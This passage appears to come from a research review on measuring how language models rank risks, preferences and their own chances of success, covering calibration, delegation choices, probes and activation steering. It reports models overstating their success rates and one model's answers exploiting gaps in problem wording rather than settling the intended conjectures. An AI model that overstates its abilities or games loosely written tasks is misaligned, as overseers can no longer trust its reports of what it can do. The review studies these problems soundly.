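If the result holds up, low agreement between formats could mean that the models have no single ordering of these outcomes, or that the formats are bad at finding it. Random noise is not a good explanation, because two similar formats gave almost the same averages. Each family of formats measures something repeatable, but it could be the wrong thing, such as a preference for longer descriptions.

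The two families may also measure different things that are both real. A forced choice measures which state the model prefers. A threshold question measures how much of an outcome the model will accept in exchange for points when told to collect as many as possible, so the answer partly reflects how strictly it follows instructions. For four outcomes, the verbal threshold varies the outcome's probability, delay, duration or number instead of its intensity. A model might prefer repetitive work to shutdown and still accept a distant or improbable shutdown for more points. Without those four outcomes, the format-dependent share falls to 77.7%, so this mismatch explains only a small part of that share.

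The researcher could test each format by adding control pairs in which one outcome is plainly a worse version of the other, such as losing all memory of past conversations and losing half of it. A format that doesn't produce the correct order for these pairs is a poor one. If all the formats pass this test but still produce different orders for shutdown and memory loss, either the formats amount to different questions or the model has no single answer.

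*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* points out that people's stated prices also shift with the framing, so a model's departures from a single scale should be compared with those of the people whose judgments it stands in for. If people disagreed with themselves as much as models do across Hung's five formats, the formats would be the most likely cause.

The low agreement is compatible with Yazan's finding that the order of 32 qualities was mostly stable under eight framings. Yazan used only pair questions, and Hung's formats also produced similar orders when they involved the same kind of choice.

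Questions about AI risk could produce more or less consistent orderings than Hung's did. Hung's formats measure different things, but pairs, lists, ratings and probabilities can all be used to ask how likely a risk is by the same date. If their orderings were still unrelated, it would be much harder to explain this by arguing that the formats measured different things.

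## Capability rankings checked against performance

A model that ranks five risks the same way in every format may still be wrong, and nobody can look up the correct ranking. Rankings of a model's own abilities can be tested more strictly. A researcher can ask the model to rank tasks by how likely it is to solve them, then give it the same tasks and compare its ranking with the results. This ranking has a correct answer, as a ranking of cities by population does, but a new model can't have read the answer anywhere, because its training ended before anyone could test it.

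The model should make its prediction and attempt the task in separate conversations. The marking also has to be reliable, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look overconfident.

### Level and order

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, for example if it solves 70% of the tasks it rates at 0.7. Suppose a model states its probability of success for five tasks and then attempts them. It gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the three tasks it solves, and 0.85 and 0.5 to the two it fails. Its average confidence is 73%, but it solves only 60% of the tasks, so its average confidence is 13 percentage points too high.

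The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the order instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Three solved and two failed tasks make six pairs:

| | Failed task at 0.85 | Failed task at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved task at 0.9 | right order | right order |
| Solved task at 0.8 | wrong order | right order |
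| Solved task at 0.6 | wrong order | right order |

Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect separation gives 1.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Subtracting 0.13 from every confidence in the example would correct the average but leave the AUROC at 0.67. A model that answered 0.6 for every task would have the right average, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its answers would not help in choosing which task to give it.

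The check is coarse when the model attempts each task only once. The AUROC only compares solved tasks with failed ones, so it ignores the order among the solved tasks. With many attempts per task, the researcher could calculate the rank correlation between the tasks' success rates and the stated probabilities.

### Predictions and choices on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In the first, the models saw 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and, without attempting them, gave a percentage chance of solving each one. The prompt warned that failing a task after predicting success would have serious consequences. Every model still overestimated its success rate.

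Most models ordered the tasks better than chance. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues had to turn off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before predicting whether it would, so the experiment doesn't show how well these models predict when they can reason first.

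The second experiment also let the model choose which jobs to take. It received nine offers in a row, each for one coding task. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. Half the tasks were within its ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. The results of earlier jobs stayed in the conversation. The team ran 512 of these sequences.

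The models' choices were roughly rational, given their estimates. Each model accepted jobs above some level of confidence and declined those below it, though the cutoff could change with the money it had won or lost so far. But the estimates were too high. If a model states 80% when its real chance is 50%, its estimate implies an average gain of 60 cents per job, but the actual average is zero. The consistency between estimates and decisions is less surprising because the required reply put the percentage just before the decision. Asking for the decision in a separate conversation would be a stronger test of whether the two formats agree.

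Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to earn money over the nine jobs, although its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separated tasks it could do from tasks it couldn't, did not improve. Its stated chances of success fell only somewhat, but by the fifth job it was accepting about half the offers, the ideal share. It profited because it took mainly the jobs it was most confident about. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs, and its profit stayed near zero. A model's confidence ranking can therefore be useful from the start but have no effect on its decisions until the model changes its cutoff for accepting jobs.

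In the third experiment, ten models worked on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, and re-estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their ranking of the tasks, but they then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, which undid the improvement. Reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their results.

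### Newer models

The newest models in those experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from the autumn of 2025. Later studies still find overconfidence. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. One was GLM-5.2, among the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, and the other two were small models with 9 billion parameters. The table gives average predicted and actual success rates on two benchmarks. The predicted rates are approximate because they are the sum of the reported success rates and the reported overconfidence.

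| Model | TBLite, predicted | TBLite, actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1, predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

Ranking the two small models by their own predictions puts them in the wrong order on both benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B predicted more successes than Tmax-9B but achieved fewer. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

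*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) tested a much stronger model on much harder tasks. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then worked on all of them for up to three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 entries that were already solved or badly formulated, which left 87.

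The model solved nine of the 87 problems, a success rate of 10.3%, but its average stated probability of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solved. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its ranking of the problems was still better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714 (0.5 is chance). It solved 6 of the 26 problems it had rated at 70% or higher and 3 of the 61 it had rated lower. Dividing every probability by six would have brought the average down to 10.3% without changing the order.

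With only nine successes, a standard formula gives the AUROC a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger because some of the solved problems were closely linked, with one argument settling two of them and another settling three. The work also had no fixed budget, so if the promising problems received more effort, the ranking would look more accurate than it was. However, the list left out every problem the model rated below 50%, and a wider range of tasks would probably have been easier to rank.

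The result also depends on what counts as a solution. The team's versions of two problems left out conditions, and the model's answers exploited those omissions. The answers were correct for the questions as written but did not settle the original conjectures. On the 92 problems that were still open when the model made its predictions, the AUROC is 0.660 if these two answers count as successes and 0.718 if they count as failures.

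Models that succeed more often aren't always better at ranking their successes above their failures. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured models' stated confidence while they worked on long tasks. Kimi K2.6 had the highest success rate and also the highest AUROC at the early stages, with 0.645 after a fifth of the work and 0.671 at the halfway point. But DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded more often than GLM-4.7 and was worse at telling its successes from its failures at the halfway point. Every model's confidence was more informative after finishing than midway.

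### Knowing the task or knowing oneself

A model can get a good AUROC without knowing anything about itself, by recognising tasks that nearly every model finds hard and giving them low confidence. The second experiment by Barkan and colleagues has this weakness. To make half the jobs solvable, the team drew them from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model that knew what language models generally find hard, but nothing about its own particular strengths, could have separated the two groups perfectly.

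*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates these effects for tasks that a model attempts several times. The between-task AUROC replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so it measures only whether the model is more confident on tasks it solves more often. The within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect it. A pooled AUROC over all attempts mixes the two. If a model reports 90% confidence on every attempt at task A and 40% on every attempt at task B, and succeeds more often on A, its pooled AUROC will be above 0.5 even though its confidence is the same for successful and failed attempts at each task.

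For a ranking of tasks, the between-task value is the relevant one. Whether the order comes from general difficulty matters only if the researcher wants to claim that the model knows its own abilities. A second model can then serve as a control. If Claude's confidence predicts Claude's results no better than Gemini's confidence does, Claude's confidence probably reflects how hard the tasks are in general rather than knowledge of its own abilities.

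Suvarna and colleagues describe two small examples, and the predictions reflect the difference between the models only in the second. On a task about a web server with login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On a task about registering a machine-learning model, GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once.

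### Solving or delegating

Instead of asking for a percentage, a researcher can ask the model to choose between attempting the task and handing it to a stronger system. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave this choice to six small open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question five times. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one answer was correct, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

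They scored the choices by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate". The F1 score for an option is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model was right when it chose that option) and recall (how often it chose that option when it should have). If a model can solve 80% of the questions and always chooses to solve, its F1 is 0.89 for solving and 0 for delegating. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.44, close to the score of about 0.45 it would get by tossing a coin.

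Without special training, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.74, and ten of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored 0.55 or below, so most of the choices were little better than uninformed ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for choosing correctly, raised the range to between 0.57 and 0.89 and barely changed their problem-solving ability. Training them to imitate correct labels left them, on average, with only about a third of that ability in mathematics and a fifth in science.

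Even a trained model can be accurate about its overall success rate and still rank questions poorly by whether it can solve them. A version of Qwen3-4B that had learned from a stronger model's explanations chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices were right. It would have done better, at 81.8%, by always choosing to solve. The version trained by reinforcement learning was right 87.8% of the time.

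For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, the trained choice scored 0.80, while methods that used only the question and no training reached at most 0.57. Measuring agreement among five separate answers scored 0.78, but it requires the model to do the task first. Repeating the task is therefore a good way to predict failure if the researcher can run it several times, and it doesn't depend on the model's self-reports.

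A model's choice to accept or delegate a task gives less information than a probability of success. Two tasks that the model accepts are tied, even if it is more likely to succeed at one, so ordering many tasks requires repeated choices or a varying penalty for failure. The choice also depends on how willing the model is to delegate, so two models with the same ordering of tasks could delegate very different numbers of them. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, found different results for multiple-choice and short-answer questions and attributed them partly to the models' different cutoffs.

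### Rating effort and ability

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other ratings predict failure better than confidence does. Twelve models answered questions from 38 kinds of tasks and then rated their answers from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions, including confidence, effort, ability, understanding and more emotional ones such as pleasantness. The team reversed the effort ratings, so low effort counted as a prediction of success.

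Effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence. On the harder tasks, the best dimension for each model had an AUROC 6.7 percentage points above confidence for proprietary models and 8.9 points above it for open models. These gains are somewhat flattering, because picking the best of seven dimensions after seeing the results favours whichever one was lucky. The pattern by task type is more useful:

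- effort was most often the best predictor on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning
- confidence and ability were most often the best on tasks that needed the model to recall facts

This makes sense, since recalling a wrong fact may take no more effort than recalling a right one. Failures were also easier to predict overall on recall tasks than on reasoning tasks.

Effort ratings may have an advantage over confidence ratings because they bunch together less and so produce fewer ties. Asking for confidence as a percentage would help test this. Still, effort ratings don't only reflect how hard a question looks, because larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings kept most of their usefulness after the team allowed for outside estimates of difficulty.

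The models gave all these ratings after answering, when they could see their own attempts. The test relevant to prediction had them reflect on a dimension first and then let them decline the question. The table shows the percentage correct among the hard questions they chose to answer.

| What the model does first | GPT-5.2 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Qwen3 30B | Llama 3.3 70B |
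|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has to answer everything | 38.5 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 26.6 |
| May decline, no reflection | 44.8 | 32.2 | 44.4 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 27.4 |
| Reflects on confidence | 45.6 | 35.2 | 45.7 | 52.8 | 29.0 | 27.8 |
| Reflects on effort | 45.7 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 53.0 | 29.4 | 27.0 |
| Reflects on ability | 43.5 | 37.4 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| Reflects on all three | 45.8 | 41.5 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 |

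Asking about effort clearly worked better than asking about confidence only for Claude. For the other models, the two were within about a point of each other. Gemini hardly ever benefited from being able to decline, although its ratings before the task predicted its failures. Like Claude 3.5 Sonnet before that model learned to turn down jobs, Gemini ordered tasks usefully but used a poor cutoff for declining them.

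DeepSeek's large gain with all three dimensions, from 38.2% to 53.4%, probably doesn't come from skipping questions alone. That would have required an F1 score of at least 0.63 for spotting failures, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues report 0.479. Unless averaging over subjects explains this discrepancy, reflecting on the question must also have changed some of DeepSeek's answers. A format for measuring confidence can therefore change the performance it is supposed to predict.

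None of these studies compares a percentage, a choice and a set of ratings in separate conversations on the same tasks, and macro-F1 scores can't be compared directly with AUROCs. On current evidence, once the model has answered, the best single rating to ask for is effort on reasoning tasks and confidence or ability on factual ones. Before the attempt, no format is consistently best. An obvious addition would be to ask the model which of two tasks it is more likely to solve. For pairs of one solved and one failed task, the share of correct answers would be directly comparable to the AUROC of the model's stated probabilities.

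Prompt wording also affects models' confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* prompted three older models, including GPT-4o, to answer as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular race, gender or age. Their confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same. Comparing one model's confidence as an expert with another's as a layperson would therefore be meaningless.

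### What AI can do at work

Researchers also ask models what AI in general can do. In the best-known example, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks that make up American jobs. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. They put each task in one of three categories: the model could do this by itself, with additional software, or not at all.

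The ranking of jobs depends on how much weight the middle category gets, which covers tasks a language model could speed up only with additional software. The study reported versions with no weight, half weight and full weight. Suppose a language model alone could speed up 40% of a translator's tasks, and additional software would add 10%. For an accountant, the figures are 20% and 60%. The translator ranks higher with no weight on the middle category (40% against 20%), but the accountant ranks higher with half weight (50% against 45%) and full weight (80% against 50%). Eloundou and colleagues also warned that GPT-4's ratings were sensitive to the wording of the instructions, the order of the prompt and the examples in it.

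These ratings can describe systems that are already out of date. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the text about language models in that data concerned much weaker ones. The instructions partly made up for this by describing the system to rate as one that could process about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year's events. A current model given the same instructions would rate the AI of 2023. Without any description, it might still rely on articles about older systems. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed five conjectures as open although published work had already settled them.

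A researcher can check whether a model's ratings reflect outdated capabilities by comparing them with the test results of an older and a current system. Suppose a model rates AI's ability to draft a letter at 9 out of 10, to translate a contract at 8 and to repair a large program at 3. If an older system succeeded at 90%, 80% and 20% of these tasks and a current one succeeds at 95%, 85% and 90%, the ratings match the older system's order but not the current one's. The researcher can then name the current system in the prompt, or supply recent test results, and see whether the model rates program repair higher.

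Asking models both "Can you do this?" and "Can AI do this?" about the same tasks would also help. Outdated training data should make answers about AI too low, while tests of models' predictions about themselves found answers that were too high, so the two questions could produce different levels and possibly different orderings. A model may also understate a capability, so agreement between formats does not prove that its answers are accurate. Checking the answers is expensive for many job tasks, because finding out whether AI halves the time a task takes requires timing people as they do it with and without AI.

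## Looking for the ordering inside the model

Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can read the probabilities behind each answer and the activations from which the model computes them. They can then check whether the activations contain an ordering of the items, and whether changing that ordering changes the answers.

### Answer probabilities

Reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly takes a single pass and removes the sampling noise. Researchers often convert them to log-odds:

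L = ln( P(A) / P(B) )

Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, and log-odds of 0.85 mean that A gets 70%.

Averaging log-odds over both orders can also correct for position bias without shrinking the margin. Suppose a model favours the cyberattack over the pandemic with log-odds of 0.85, and being listed first adds 1 to an option's log-odds. The cyberattack then has log-odds of 1.85 (86%) when listed first and −0.15 (46%) when listed second. Averaging the percentages gives 66%, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.85, which converts to the correct 70%. This works only if the bias adds the same amount in both orders, and it doesn't remove the effects of wording, which are present in both numbers.

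This precision helps measure small effects. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) compares conversations that differ in one token, the model's own earlier "Yes" or "No", and measures how much this changes the log-odds of the model's next answer. The same method could show how much a model's answer about a pair of risks affects its next answer in the same conversation.

The two answer letters may not account for all the probability. If "A" has 30%, "B" has 10% and the word "I" has 60%, comparing only the letters gives a 75% preference for A, but most runs would begin with "I" and might end in a refusal. Researchers should therefore report the letters' total probability as well as their ratio.

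Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities, or provide them only for the few most likely tokens. The probabilities also mean less when the model reasons before answering. Forcing an immediate answer avoids this problem, but the model might have chosen differently after reasoning.

A model's activations can also contain information that its answers don't express. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 80 questions about cause and effect in four forms, including yes/no, true/false and A/B. The model's accuracy stayed below 40% in every form, while a probe reading its activations reached about 97%. The correct answer was always affirmative, so a bias toward answering no could explain much of the failure. Changing the form would not have revealed this bias, because the negative answer was wrong in all four.

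### How a probe works

A probe is a simple model that reads a quantity, such as an item's latent score, from the activations. Training a linear probe takes three steps:

1. Put each item into the same prompt and record the activations at one layer and one token, often near the end of the prompt.
2. Fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum comes close to the item's score.
3. Apply the weights to items left out of the fit and compare the predictions with their scores.

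If h₁ to hₙ are the activations, the predicted score is

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The third step is essential because the probe has so many weights. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 activations per token at each layer, so a probe trained on only five risks could almost certainly reproduce any of their 120 possible orders. A researcher has to train the probe on hundreds or thousands of other harms and then apply it to the five risks.

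*Utility Engineering* had language models read each outcome alone, and trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's fitted score. It then tested how well the probes' scores predicted the models' choices between outcomes. Accuracy rose with layer depth and model size, and in larger models it approached the accuracy of scores fitted directly to the choices.

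This suggests that larger models represent something about an outcome that helps predict their later choices, even before they see the alternative. But this representation could be quite crude, since a probe that detected only how pleasant each outcome sounds would probably do fairly well with outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact. The paper also left directly changing these representations for future work, so it doesn't show that the models use them to choose.

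### A ranking probe without labels

In an earlier project, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) looked for orderings without using any scores. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* began by comparing three kinds of prompts on six datasets, whose items included countries to order by size and product reviews to order by how favourable they were. The models answered yes/no questions about pairs, scored single items from 0 to 10, or built a ranked list by repeatedly picking the top remaining item. Lists did worse than pairs and, to the team's surprise, worse than single-item scores. Pairs may have done better than lists partly because errors in a few pairs often cancel out in the final ranking.

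The team then trained a probe on activations from prompts about single items, such as "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank. The most successful version takes three items at a time and adjusts the weights until one of the first two is clearly closer in score to the third. No label specifies which one, so training has to find a direction that separates the items consistently across all the triples.

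For the two small models, with 100 and 124 million parameters, the probe usually ranked the items better than prompting did. The gap was narrower for a model with 7 billion parameters. Larger models' answers seem to reflect more of what a probe can read from their activations.

A probe of this kind doesn't identify which end of its scale is the top, so the evaluation counted a completely reversed ranking as correct. This inflates the scores. For five items in random order, Kendall's tau averages 0, but its absolute value averages 0.33. Prompting was scored the same way, so this shouldn't by itself explain the probe's advantage.

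More seriously, a probe trained without labels may find whatever difference is most prominent. Stoehr and colleagues mention this objection to an earlier method and argue that theirs is less affected, since they test it against known rankings. But a probe trained on the five AI risks might sort them by how digital they sound, and the researcher would have no correct order to check the result against.

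### Changing activations to change answers

In steering, researchers add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model processes the prompt. If the direction encodes the ordering, adding it should change the answers far more than adding a random direction of the same size.

Early experiments did this with facts. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) found directions that follow properties such as a person's year of birth. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, then tested whether Llama 3 8B uses such information in comparisons, such as whether one person was born before another. They could predict birth year, death year and latitude well from the activations (R² above 0.8, where 1 is perfect). For birth and death years, steering changed many more answers than steering in a random direction.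 For latitude, the difference was small and the model's comparisons were correct at most 56% of the time, so the model seemed to make little use of the latitude information in its activations.

This experiment measured the share of answers that changed, in any direction. A stricter test is to predict the direction beforehand, as *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) did for Qwen3-4B's choices among the numbers from 1 to 30. It edited one internal unit expected to favour 17 over 23 and another expected to do the opposite, then repeated both edits in the opposite direction. Across 18 prompts, 70 of the 72 edits had the predicted effect and the other two had almost none. On the 12 original prompts, edits to the first unit changed the odds between the two numbers by a factor of about 1.9 on average, compared with 1.06 for a control edit.

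A model can also compare two items without using an overall score for either. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied how models compare lengths given in different units. Interventions on each length's total size had some effect, but interventions on the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units controlled the answers better. Similarly, a model might rank a pandemic against a cyberattack by comparing their death tolls and frequencies separately. Its activations could still contain an overall severity score for each risk, even if that score has little effect on the ranking.

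*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) used a probe to sort maths problems into levels of difficulty from the activations at the last token. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), steering a model along a difficulty direction towards "easy" improved its performance on maths problems, while steering towards "hard" mostly lowered it. Connecting this to how a model ranks its own abilities would require checking whether steering also changes its stated chance of success.

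### A direction for preferences

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on preferences. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B chose which of two user requests to fulfil, drawn from a set of 6,000 that included maths problems, stories and harmful instructions. The team fitted latent scores to the choices. It trained a probe on 4,000 of the requests, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

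| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with scores of new requests | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation on topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Change in probability of choosing the steered request | 0.94 | 0.06 |

For the last row, the team added the direction to the words of one request and subtracted it from those of the other. In Gemma, slightly stronger steering on 150 pairs moved the probability of choosing a request from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction had no effect. The team chose the strongest setting after seeing the results, but the effect is far too large to be explained by that choice.

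In Qwen, the probe read the preferences even better, but steering barely worked. The test covered only ten pairs, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer. Qwen may therefore still use the direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures reading and steering separately because a direction that is good for one may not be good for the other.

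Steering only one of two harmless requests in Gemma worked much better downwards than upwards. Gilg and colleagues suggest this happened because most of these requests already had high scores. Grave risks might show the same pattern on a severity scale, so researchers should try pushing each risk down as well as up.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that the log-odds of a preference at first change roughly in proportion to the steering strength, but that this relationship no longer holds when the steering is too strong. An answer that changes only at extreme strengths is therefore poor evidence that the model normally uses the steered direction.

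### What else might a probe be reading?

A probe may be detecting sentiment, word frequency or how often people call each item catastrophic. Testing it on new items won't reveal this if those features also correlate with their ordering.

Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that represents what a text is about. This probe predicted the scores less well than the main probe, and the gap was larger on topics left out of training. This suggests that the main probe uses information beyond the topic, although a better encoder might narrow the gap.

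A stronger check keeps the request the same and changes how the model values it. The team wrote a ten-sentence biography for the model to adopt, then changed one sentence, for example from finding talks on AI fascinating to finding them dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen, the request related to that sentence had the largest change in probe score out of 50 requests. A probe that tracked only a request's topic or tone couldn't have produced this result.

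The evidence from personas is less clear. When the prompt told Gemma to play a cruel character, the main probe switched from scoring harmless texts higher to scoring harmful ones higher, while the encoder's scores kept their original order. But the gap between the encoder's scores for harmless and harmful texts shrank by about two thirds, from 3.23 to 1.01. The main probe reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read it after a prewritten reply.

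For risks, the equivalent would be to add a relevant fact to the prompt, such as that a new vaccine protects against every known and engineered virus. The probe's score for an engineered pandemic should then fall, while its score for a cyberattack should stay about the same. If the probe measured only how alarming the phrase sounds, the pandemic's score would not change.

### Is the direction necessary?

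Steering shows that a direction can influence the choice, but the model may not depend on that direction to choose. Gilg and colleagues tested this by removing the direction from Gemma's activations. The model's usual choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at the layer where steering worked best. When they removed a random direction instead, the usual choice stayed the same in fewer pairs, between 75% and 96%.

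The team favors the explanation that many directions contribute to the choice, so the model can still choose without this one. It also considers that removing any single direction may be too small a change to matter, but this fits poorly with the effect of the random directions. Removing several related directions at once would be a better test. Further probes, trained after removing the first direction, still predicted preferences on familiar topics but failed on new ones, so the first direction differs from the others in some way.

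It also matters where researchers read the activations. In another experiment, the team presented a pair of requests in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. This reversed the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 tests. A model with a stable preference picks the same request in both orders, so copying the winner's identity would not change its choice. The copied activations must often have carried the winner's position instead. A probe trained at that point in a pair question could therefore learn "the second option" rather than "the pandemic".

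A common way of building steering directions has a similar weakness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that fills in "A" or "B" as the answer to a two-option question, records the activations at that letter, and subtracts the average for one kind of answer from the average for the other. Using each letter equally often for both kinds of answer removes a simple preference for A or B, but the direction still comes from activations at an answer letter, which ratings and open answers don't have.

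### Testing one direction in several formats

If a model has a general ordering, it should survive a change of question format inside the model as well as in its answers. The closest experiment is in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025), which gave 175 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, to Qwen2.5-14B. In one format the model supported or opposed each statement, and in the other it rated the statement from 0 to 9.

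For each format, Lu and colleagues found the direction along which the activations varied most. The two directions were most similar at layer 28, with a correlation of 0.761. Steering along the direction from the support-or-oppose format also changed the model's ratings and the conclusions of its open-ended answers, so the model seems to use related internal representations in all three formats.

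But these may represent general agreement rather than an ordering of the statements. The direction was almost identical (a correlation of 0.995) to one that separated true from false statements about the alphabet. Steering along it makes the model more likely to endorse whatever it is judging, so the experiment shows that steering can change the level of the ratings but not that it can change their order.

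A test for risks would have to move one item relative to the others. The researcher could train a probe on pairwise choices about hundreds of harms, then check whether it predicts how the model rates and sorts the five AI risks. The researcher would then steer along the probe's direction only at the words "an engineered pandemic" and ask new questions in several formats. The table shows the results to expect if the direction represents likelihood and if it only makes the phrase more prominent.

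| Question | Direction represents likelihood | Direction makes the phrase more prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two risks is more likely? | Pandemic wins more often | Pandemic wins more often |
| Which of two risks is less likely? | Pandemic wins less often | Pandemic wins more often |
| How likely is a pandemic, from 1 to 7? | Rating rises | Little change |
| Sort all five risks by likelihood | Pandemic moves up, the rest keep their order | Pandemic may move up |

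Reversing the rating scale would also check for general agreement. If 7 means "very unlikely", a direction that represents likelihood should lower the pandemic's score, whereas one that only favours high numbers would raise it. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out every explanation based on a request's prominence, so the reversed question would help test their direction too.

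No published study seems to have run this complete test on risks. Even a positive result would apply only to the contexts tested. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that pushed answers about chakras one way in an empty conversation and the opposite way after a long one. The same direction had a similar effect in both contexts on questions about consciousness. A ranking of risks therefore needs testing both at the start of a conversation and after a long discussion of one of the risks.

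### Can a model report its own ordering?

The simplest alternative is to ask the model what its ranking is. The stated ranking is informative only if it depends on the same internal state as the model's choices. Hung's correlation of 0.99 between choices and predicted choices would fit this, but a model could also predict its choices by answering each pair question in advance.

*Looking Inward* (2025), by Binder and colleagues, addressed this by training a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better, so it seemed to have some information about itself that the second couldn't learn from those examples. It had this advantage on simple tasks after special training, but not on more complex tasks. The result supports asking a model with this training which of two risks it would choose, but gives much weaker support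 for trusting its account of how it would rank risks in every format.

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested self-reports by inserting the activations for a concept into a model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. The best Claude models named the concept in only about a fifth of trials. Self-reports can therefore reflect an internal state, though they often miss it. Noticing an inserted concept is also much simpler than reporting the order of several risks.

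Some steering results suggest a way to test self-reported rankings. In examples from Gilg and colleagues, steering along the preference direction moved Gemma's rating of its own willingness from 0 to 12 on a scale that ended at 10. The self-rating clearly changed, but a score above the maximum also suggests that the steering disrupted the model's normal answers. Researchers could use weaker steering to raise one risk in the model's pairwise choices, then ask for the model's own ranking in a new run with the same steering. If the stated ranking kept the old order, it would be a poor guide to the choices.

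The model's stated reasons would not be enough to show how it ordered the risks. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen whether toads are frogs, it stressed the differences between them if steered towards "No" and cited their shared classification if steered towards "Yes". A model could similarly justify either order of two risks with an explanation that sounds sensible but has little to do with why it gave that order.
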